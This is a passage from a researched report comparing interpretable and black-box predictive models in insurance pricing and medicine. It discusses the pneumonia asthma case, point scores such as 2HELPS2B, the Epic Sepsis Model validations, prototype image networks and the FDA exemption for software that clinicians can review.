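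Akur8 also sells help with regulatory approval. Its software produces filing exhibits that follow the NAIC's white paper. In January 2026 it bought Matrisk AI and added a tool that searches competitors' filings and helps insurers anticipate regulators' objections, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Insurtech Akur8 Strengthens Insurance Pricing with Acquisition of Matrisk AI* (2026). Insurers still pay for new models even though filings can become public, which leaves them with less secrecy than Fair Isaac had for its bureau scores.

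The company reported more than 50 customers in 2022. Its profile at the research firm Celent later listed more than 80 in over 40 countries, including AXA, Generali and Munich Re. Akur8 now says in *Next-Gen Pricing and Reserving Platform* that it has over 300 insurers as customers, but this includes users of its software for estimating future claim payments. The company also targets smaller insurers. FF News' *Akur8's Core Platform Selected by Mutual Capital Analytics* announced a deal in February 2026 with a firm that serves regional companies.

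Although these numbers come from the vendor, they are good evidence that companies will pay for interpretable models. They don't show as clearly that companies do so because of regulatory inspection, since many of the customers are European, and European Union law generally bars national regulators from requiring prior approval of premiums.

Akur8 gives another reason in *The truth about GAMs, GLMs and GBMs in insurance pricing*, a white paper on Celent's website. Customers choose their insurer, so prices that are too low attract them. Suppose a rare type of driver costs an insurer $1,500 a year, but its model sets the price at $900. If 50 of its 100,000 customers are of this type, the error barely affects the model's average accuracy. But if 5,000 more such drivers notice the low price and switch to the insurer, it loses another $3 million a year and may not find out until the claims come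 in. An actuary who can read the formula has a better chance of noticing the problem before then. The argument is only partly convincing, because a GLM can also underprice some drivers when it leaves out an important combination of characteristics.

### Black boxes around the filed formula

Rate filing covers prices, but generally not the models that insurers use to flag suspicious claims or choose whom to advertise to. Akur8's white paper contrasts pricing with fraud detection and marketing, where a model that predicts well on average is often good enough, but it gives no figures on how common black boxes are in those areas. The lack of a filing duty is also not the only difference, because a missed fraud costs the insurer one claim, while a price set too low can attract thousands of customers.

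Black boxes also help design the formulas that insurers file. In the early 2020s Akur8 said it had not met an insurer that used boosted trees to set technical prices in production, but that insurers' data teams used them widely for exploration. Actuaries have used collections of decision trees, for example, to sort vehicles into rating classes. The program finds vehicles that are similar in weight, engine size and body style, and uses claims on common ones to estimate the risk of rare ones. The filed formula then needs only a class for each vehicle and a factor for each class.

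A readable model can also expose errors in the exploration. Akur8 describes an insurer whose boosted trees were suspiciously accurate. The insurer built an additive model on the same data, saw which combinations of characteristics produced the accuracy, and found that they contained information recorded only after the event. Akur8 has an obvious interest in telling this story, but Rudin also says that readable models help people find this kind of data error.

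Some filed formulas include the output of a black box as a single row. A credit-based insurance score or a telematics score, which rates driving from sensor data, may come from a complex model, while the factor table shows only ten tiers and their factors. The NAIC advises reviewers to examine such scores as closely as the main model, but acknowledges that reviewers may be unable to get the inputs. As with the external risk estimate in the Duke model, a reviewer can see how each tier affects the premium but not why a particular driver is in it.

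## The pneumonia model and the point scores doctors use

Doctors adopted readable point scores even though they faced nothing like the insurers' filing rules or the lenders' duty to give reasons. Probably the best-known argument for readable models also comes from medicine. It is the case of a 1990s neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, which its developers decided not to try on patients.

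### Eight ways to predict a death

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients died in hospital, but many of the others could have recovered at home, more cheaply and in more comfort. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a model that would help doctors identify these lower-risk patients. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

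The team used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30 per cent of all patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died, with every model. When they selected between 10 and 60 per cent of patients, the error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that they would need at least 27,000 cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model.

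The models differed far more in size. The neural network used all 46 inputs and about 600 weights. One version of logistic regression needed nine inputs and ten numbers, and the team converted it into a paper form as a trial. A rule learner's models had between 90 and 427 if-then rules, so they were readable only in small pieces.

The neural network had a clearer lead on a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) report an AUC of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression. But something had probably gone wrong with the logistic regression, because it had scored 0.828 when the team trained it on fewer patients. The rule learner reached 0.851 and a simple probability model 0.854, and neither was reliably worse than the network.

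### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples of the rule learner's output on the larger dataset, including a rule that puts a patient at high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the rule learner also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

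The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. But the group wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit. If it rated asthma patients as low risk, hospitals might send them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The larger dataset covered only hospitalized patients. To apply it to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die if treated at home, which is clearly not true of asthma patients.

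Since the rule learner had learned this pattern, the team assumed that the neural network had learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or removing the asthma input. They worried more about unknown faults. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending those women home. The team therefore decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. That model had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

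This account comes from the 2015 paper, whose lead author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original networks. The 1995 and 1997 papers mention neither the asthma rule nor the decision, though the 1997 paper calls it a weakness that people cannot easily inspect a network or add medical knowledge to it. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, even argues for seeking the most accurate model possible. It estimates that the network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, while doctors sent 280, with five deaths or other serious outcomes in each group. That estimate assumes that the extra patients would have done as well at home as they did in hospital.

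The case against the network would be weaker today. A team could switch the asthma input on and off for many patients, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for such questions, and see that the predicted risk falls when asthma is switched on. With 46 inputs, the team could test each one this way. It could also constrain the network, as lenders do with their models, so that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. Checking every combination of inputs would still be impractical, and someone would have to recognise that a result was medically wrong.

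### Curves that a doctor can redraw

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with an additive model that also had terms for pairs of inputs. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The left side is the log odds of death, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve for one input. Each fⱼₖ covers two inputs together and can be drawn as a coloured grid. The program fits the single curves first. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how well they explain the remaining errors, and keeps as many of the top pairs as improve predictions on data held back from training. On the pneumonia data it kept ten pairs, which with the 46 single curves gave the model 56 terms.

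Unlike a plain additive model, a model with pair terms can express the rule in the earlier fever-and-cough example. In the pneumonia model, one such term combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because they have had cancer since childhood.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
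| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on these data, so the readable additive model roughly matched it. Much of the improvement over logistic regression probably came from the shapes of the curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 69 to 72. When the team gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

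In the new model, the asthma pattern is a graph that is lower for patients with asthma than for those without. A doctor can flatten the graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's other terms and the constant add up to −2.0 and that asthma contributes −0.3. The total is −2.3, which corresponds to a 9 per cent risk of death. With the asthma term at zero, the predicted risk is 12 per cent, and with the term at +0.5, it is 18 per cent. Predictions for patients without asthma change only if the doctor also moves their side of the graph.

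Editing the curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because a retrained model could relearn part of the pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. But the doctor cannot work out where to put the new curve from the records, because they contain no asthma patients whom hospitals left untreated. The +0.5 in the example would be a medical judgement, and it would probably lower the model's AUC on the old data slightly.

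The curves also exposed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero, leaving no values in that range.

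The team also built a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each and performed as well as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783. But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review, so the team sorted them by how much each one raised a particular patient's risk. For one patient, the top six terms were all for drugs that pointed to aggressive chemotherapy.

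Caruana and colleagues present both models as case studies and do not report that either was used on patients. The pneumonia records were more than 25 years old when the paper appeared. The work had more influence through its software. Yin Lou, one of the developers, published the code, and in 2019 Microsoft released InterpretML, a free package that includes the explainable boosting machine, the same kind of model that trailed the best black boxes on TabArena. GAM Changer, a later free tool, lets users edit the curves on screen. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a medical model with an AUC of 0.95 is unsafe until an expert can understand and edit it.

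### The scores that spread

The pneumonia research did produce a model that doctors use, but it was a point score. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also used data from 14,199 hospital patients, and it sorted people into five risk classes. Michael Fine, its lead author, was a co-author of the machine learning comparison too. The rule, now called the Pneumonia Severity Index, adds up points for about 20 facts about the patient. It neither adds nor subtracts points for asthma, so it avoids the network's suspected error, but a doctor still has to remember that asthma may be a reason to admit someone.

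CURB-65, a British score from 2003, uses only five factors, with one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A confused 72-year-old who breathes 32 times a minute but has normal urea and blood pressure scores 3, which counts as severe. The Pneumonia Severity Index is somewhat better than CURB-65 at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive, but it takes longer to complete.

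Cardiologists use a similar score, CHA2DS2-VASc, to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and to help decide who needs drugs to prevent blood clots. It gives two points each for an earlier stroke and for being 75 or older, and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being 65 to 74, and female sex. In 2024 European guidelines dropped the point for female sex, a change doctors could apply at once by no longer adding that point.

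The developers of all these scores published them in medical journals, where any doctor could copy them. Most of the developers were academics who did not need to sell the scores. The machine learning work on pneumonia also had public funding, from the National Science Foundation and the National Library of Medicine.

### A seizure score built by machine learning

Many patients with brain injuries have seizures that cause no visible movement. Continuous EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect them, but it requires expensive equipment and people trained to read the recordings. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of seizures. Its developers, who included Rudin, modelled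 it on CHADS2, the predecessor of CHA2DS2-VASc, and chose the name as a reminder of the items in the score.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges (repeated bursts on one side of the brain) or either of two related patterns | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
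| An earlier seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |

Developers of such scores often fit a logistic regression and then round its weights, which can make the score much less accurate. Three findings with weights of 0.4 would each round to zero, although together they matter more than one finding with a weight of 1. Struck and colleagues instead used RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the best combination of whole-number points. They limited it to six findings and weights between −10 and 10, and applied it to 5,427 recordings from three hospitals.

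The 2HELPS2B score had an AUC of 0.819. Conventional logistic regression with the same limits reached 0.821, but its predicted risks were typically 8.9 percentage points away from the actual seizure rates, compared with 2.7 points for 2HELPS2B. Without the limits, logistic regression used 21 inputs and reached an AUC of 0.837, so keeping the score readable lowered the AUC by 0.018.

A formula that fits on one line reproduces all the published risks:

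risk of a seizure = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)).

For example, a patient with bleeding in the brain recently had a twitching arm, which may have been a seizure, and the first hour of EEG shows lateralized periodic discharges. The suspected seizure and the discharges each add one point, so the score is 2 and the risk is 1 / (1 + e), or 27 per cent. Without the twitching, the score would be 1 and the risk 12 per cent. If the discharges also came faster than two a second, the score would be 3 and the risk 50 per cent.

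*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804, close to the original figure.

| Score | Predicted risk | Had seizures, original patients | Had seizures, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
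| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The predictions held up well, though in both groups patients with a score of 2 had more seizures than the formula predicts. Several of the score's developers also ran this test, but on different patients.

The team then used the times of first seizures to work out how long to monitor people who had none in the first hour. Patients with a score of 0 need one hour of monitoring, those with a score of 1 need 12 hours, and those with a score of 2 or more need at least 24. At those points, the chance of missing a later seizure within the 72 hours studied is 3 to 4 per cent. The patient in the example therefore needs at least a day of EEG. Doctors still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A doctor who wanted the chance of a missed seizure to be under 2 per cent would have to monitor a patient with a score of 1 for 29 hours.

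### 2HELPS2B in hospitals

Duke University's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) describes the score as "used in hospitals everywhere", a publicity claim that doesn't give the number of hospitals. Duke's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* is more specific, reporting combined savings of $6.1 million and use at four more hospitals.

Studies of individual hospitals show more clearly how doctors respond. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* covers 235 patients in a unit where the doctor in charge and the EEG specialist discussed the score daily. Monitoring times fell at every risk level, and the fall was statistically significant for low-risk patients.

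*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes three hospital sites in Texas that added the score and the recommended monitoring time to EEG reports in January 2025, using a template in Epic, their electronic record system. The table shows average hours of monitoring for patients who scored 0 to 2 and had no seizures during EEG.

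| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5 per cent reduction, but this appears to compare December, the month with the longest average, with February, the month with the shortest. The average fell about 16 per cent, from about 27 hours over the two months before the change to 22.6 over the four months after it. The study was small and had no comparison group. All 18 patients who had seizures after the change had scored above 2, which supports the score's safety.

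Even so, doctors monitored patients with a score of 0 for 16 times as long as the score recommends. They could see both the score and the recommendation but followed them only partly. Some had good reasons. Many of the longest recordings were of patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, for whom the score is not meant. Valaparla and colleagues also found that doctors tended to continue monitoring heavily sedated patients.

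### What persuaded doctors

Readability alone does not explain which models doctors took up. A person can read both the Pneumonia Severity Index and the additive model of 2015, which appear to draw on the same records. Doctors can calculate the index on a sheet of paper, while the additive model requires a computer and up to 46 inputs. The index was also published 18 years earlier, in a leading medical journal, so the comparison cannot show how much each advantage mattered.

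Hand calculation probably mattered most at the beginning, as it did for the clerks who used the first credit scorecards. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the ideal pneumonia model would let a physician do the calculations on paper. A bedside score had to be short, which also made it readable, whether or not anyone wanted it to be.

Guidelines then influenced which of the short scores doctors used. British guidelines recommend CURB-65 for pneumonia, while American ones prefer the longer but more accurate index. If convenience or accuracy alone determined the choice, both countries would probably have chosen the same score. Following a guideline also gives a doctor some protection if a patient scored as low risk later dies, and a hospital's own model cannot provide that protection as easily.

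Doctors' habits helped newer scores that looked like the old ones. Struck and colleagues could have offered hospitals the more accurate 21-input model, but they wanted one that doctors could use as they already used CHADS2. The lost accuracy may have mattered little in practice, because the score leads to only three recommendations (1, 12 or 24 hours) and a slightly better ranking of patients would often leave the advice unchanged.

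Electronic records make it less important that a score can be calculated by hand. Doctors can now enter the findings for 2HELPS2B in an online calculator, and the Texas hospitals built the score into their reporting software. A record system that can add up six findings can also run a model with hundreds of inputs, and hospitals can buy such models from the companies that supply their software.

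## Sepsis alerts and image readers sold to hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known model that US hospitals get from a records supplier. It warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail and often kills. Epic, a leading maker of electronic records software, built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and keeps updating it, and each hospital sets the score at which staff get an alert.

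The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Someone with the weights and enough time could have followed the calculation, but Epic did not publish the weights. Secrecy therefore made the model a black box to most people, as it did with COMPAS in the courts.

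### How the sepsis model spread

By 2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. These hospitals already kept their records in Epic's software, which held the model's inputs and could show its alerts on a screen that doctors had open anyway. A rival would first have had to connect its system to those records. Epic also gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to a 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

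Later survey data fit this account. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 per cent of hospitals with the market-leading records vendor used predictive AI in 2024, against 50 per cent of hospitals with other vendors. Among the hospitals that used it, 80 per cent got at least some of it from their records vendor. After allowing for size, location, ownership and membership of a health system, hospitals with a leading vendor were still about 21 percentage points more likely to use machine learning, so the gap does not seem to arise only because larger and richer hospitals choose the leading vendor. The survey counted traditional statistical models as predictive AI, so it does not show how many of the models were black boxes.

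Accuracy may have played some part. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, compared Epic's model with a bedside early-warning score on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. The model had an AUC of 0.73, and the bedside score had an AUC of 0.62. Both figures appear to come from treating the scores as yes-or-no alerts at a single threshold, so they are not directly comparable with AUCs from other studies. The team also found that the Epic score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff first tested the patient's blood for lactate, a common test when they suspect sepsis.

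### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the first independent validation, using the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the team checked whether high scores came before sepsis.

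The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model produced these results:

- It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total.
- It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709.
- About 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.
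- Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

An alert is most useful for patients whom doctors are not already treating. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment they might have started sooner.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Michigan used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after doctors had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of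 77,000 Michigan patients, which again found that the model looked accurate mainly on predictions it made after patients had begun tests or treatment.

This is similar to the asthma problem in the pneumonia data, where the records also mixed the patient's illness with the doctors' treatment of it. The first version of the sepsis alert used antibiotics as an input. Anyone reading a list of its weights could have asked why a warning system gave points for treatment that had already started.

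### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that Michigan had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

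The point about the threshold is valid for the number of alerts but not for the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already misses.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula on their own systems, and Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that clinicians could hover over a score to see its inputs. If so, hundreds of hospitals could read the model, but few seem to have noticed what was wrong with it. A model's readability helps only if somebody has the time and training to read it, and a hospital that gets a model with its records software may assume that the vendor has checked it.

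In other outside tests, the first version's AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and can be trained on a hospital's own patients. Epic also switched to a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, setting the threshold at each to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

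| Health system | Alert threshold | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. The new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The black box clearly outperformed the fairly simple formula it replaced, but Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training at the same time, and nobody has published a test of a logistic regression with the same improvements.

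Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The model's measured performance also depends on how a hospital defines sepsis and when it stops counting predictions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts before deciding whether to use it. AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. Under the definition Epic had used for training, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for a lactate test.

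In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the weaker first version, by Epic's count, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. The first version's place in software hospitals already had explains both its adoption and its continued use better than complexity or accuracy does. It was a regression model, so greater complexity cannot explain its success. Hospitals may have believed Epic's accuracy figures when they adopted it, but accuracy does not explain why so many kept it.

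### Medical images

Hospitals could choose readable bedside scores for sepsis, but they had no such alternative to software that finds a tumour or a bleed in a scan. Older image software measured features that engineers had chosen by hand, such as the roundness of a lump, but deep learning overtook it in the 2010s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In July 2025 the list had about 1,250 entries, more than three-quarters of them in radiology, and it has grown since.

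These networks can learn the wrong thing without ordinary accuracy tests revealing it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Saliency maps can expose such obvious cases, but they show a doctor only which areas of the image influenced the network, not which features in those areas it used. Grote also cites an experiment in which several kinds of saliency map often hardly changed when researchers replaced a trained network with an untrained one.

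Prototype networks, the alternative that Rudin proposes, make the comparison with known cases part of the prediction itself. The original version, ProtoPNet, was the one that recognised birds. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary neural network layers divide the image into a grid of patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers.
2. The network holds a set of prototypes for each class. During training, it replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of that class, so a person can look at it.
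3. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch in the new image and converts the distance between them, d, into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.

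Suppose a network has to decide whether a breast lump has a spiky edge, which often means cancer, or a smooth one. It has two prototypes for each, and all the weights are 1. The squared distances to the spiky prototypes are 0.1 and 1, which give similarities of 2.4 and 0.7. The smooth prototypes are further away, at 3 and 5, so their similarities are only 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 3.1 for spiky and 0.5 for smooth, which convert to a 93 per cent probability of a spiky edge. A radiologist can see that most of the spiky total came from one stored image, put that image next to the new one and decide whether the two look alike.

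A team that included Rudin built a mammography version in 2021. It first scores the type of edge in this way, then estimates the chance of cancer from those scores. Radiologists marked the relevant edges on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using anything else. According to Grote, the radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, about seven points higher than the network. The developers reported that the network classified edges at least as accurately as a black box trained on the same images. Grote objects that this comparison doesn't show how the network would perform against the best unconstrained systems, and that nobody has shown that it helps doctors make fewer mistakes. He also doubts that the approach would work for diseases whose visible signs doctors do not yet understand.

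The network is also only partly readable. A radiologist can see which two patches it matched but not why, because the distance between them is computed by layers that nobody can follow. The patches might be similar in brightness but not in shape. Grote calls such hybrids moderately interpretable. He distinguishes them from regressions and small decision trees, which he thinks are unlikely to perform as well as the best networks on images.

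No prototype network appears to have reached the market as an authorised device. Vendors of image software mainly have to convince the FDA that a product is safe and accurate enough for its purpose, and they can do this with a black box. An interpretable network would cost more to develop, partly because radiologists have to mark the training images, and would be no easier to get authorised.

### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

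For other kinds of medical software, US law does reward transparency. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
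- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The exemption can save a developer the cost and delay of FDA review, which is a commercial reason to show how the software reached its advice. But the first condition excludes all image readers, including interpretable ones such as prototype networks, so the exemption creates no such incentive in the field where black boxes are most dominant.

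The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Software counted as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation rather than a range of options, a risk score for a particular disease, or advice on an urgent decision. Read literally, this covered even an online calculator for a published bedside score, although the agency has a separate policy of leaving simple medical calculators alone. To meet the exemption's last condition, developers were to describe the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language, and tell doctors about missing or unusual inputs.

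The guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. By then, the first version of Epic's sepsis software had reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Other companies have gone through that review. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 for one authorised product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, on patients from outside its development data.

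In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that recommends a single option. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change should also help some long-range risk scores. Urgent alerts remain a problem for developers, since a doctor who has minutes to act cannot review the basis of the advice.

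The revision makes it easier for language models to qualify for the exemption. A tool that answers a doctor's question about a drug and links to the guideline it used lets her check the answer against that guideline, and it can now name one treatment where the guideline does. She can review the evidence for the answer without learning how the model produced it, so a black box can meet a condition that sounds like a demand for transparency, much as lenders can use SHAP to meet their duty to give reasons. The exemption does not cover a chatbot that advises patients or a language model that interprets an X-ray. Long or complicated cases are harder to classify, because if a model weighs hundreds of entries in a patient's record, a list of sources may not be enough for a doctor to judge the recommendation without relying on the model.

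### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that medicine should not require readable models. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely on these drugs because trials show they work. London would hold predictive models to the same standard, preferably with randomised trials, and calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma make a similar argument, but would base trust in an opaque model on a broader range of evidence: validation, robustness tests, its record in use and expert judgement.

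Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate prediction helps patients only through what doctors do with it. They cite research showing that experts often reject advice from a system they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well. If doctors ignore an accurate black box but follow a slightly less accurate model that they understand, patients may do better with the second model. They conclude that always preferring accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice. Citing Rudin, they also question whether interpretable models have to be less accurate.

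Their argument depends on how doctors behave, and not all the evidence supports it. In the Texas hospitals that adopted the 2HELPS2B seizure score, doctors could follow how every point was scored and still monitored low-risk patients for far longer than recommended. Grote cites research in which people had trouble spotting errors even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study of citizens' juries whose members cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other fields.

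Grote nevertheless thinks London's comparison with drugs fails in an important respect. A drug that works in a well-designed trial will usually work in similar patients elsewhere, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city if staff record data differently. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, then could not grade many images taken at a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Grote prefers models whose workings doctors know reasonably well, but accepts that better results from black boxes could overturn this preference.

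The history of the sepsis model partly supports each side. Hospitals had access to the formula, according to Epic, but only an outside test showed how badly the model performed, as London would expect. However, that test came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, and the second version's results vary so much between sites that one good trial would not show that it works at every hospital. To explain and fix the failure, people had to know how Epic had defined sepsis and which inputs it had used. A vendor can provide that information without building a model that a doctor can follow from start to finish, but it has to disclose more than a score.

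The downside of insisting on readable models also depends on how much accuracy doctors would give up. For pneumonia and seizures, the loss was about 0.02 in AUC or less. Microsoft AI reports a far larger difference, between its diagnostic system and physicians, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its account of a study Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The system, MAI-DxO, runs on language models. It and generalist physicians worked through the same cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

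A gap that large makes London's argument much more persuasive, because a hospital that refused the system for being opaque could be accepting many wrong diagnoses. But the cases were simulated, and the study compared the system with doctors, not with a readable model. It also measured correct diagnoses without checking whether patients recovered. On a ward, the system would depend on incomplete records and on what patients remember to mention, and a doctor would still have to decide whether to act on its answer.

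## COMPAS and its transparent rivals in predicting reoffending

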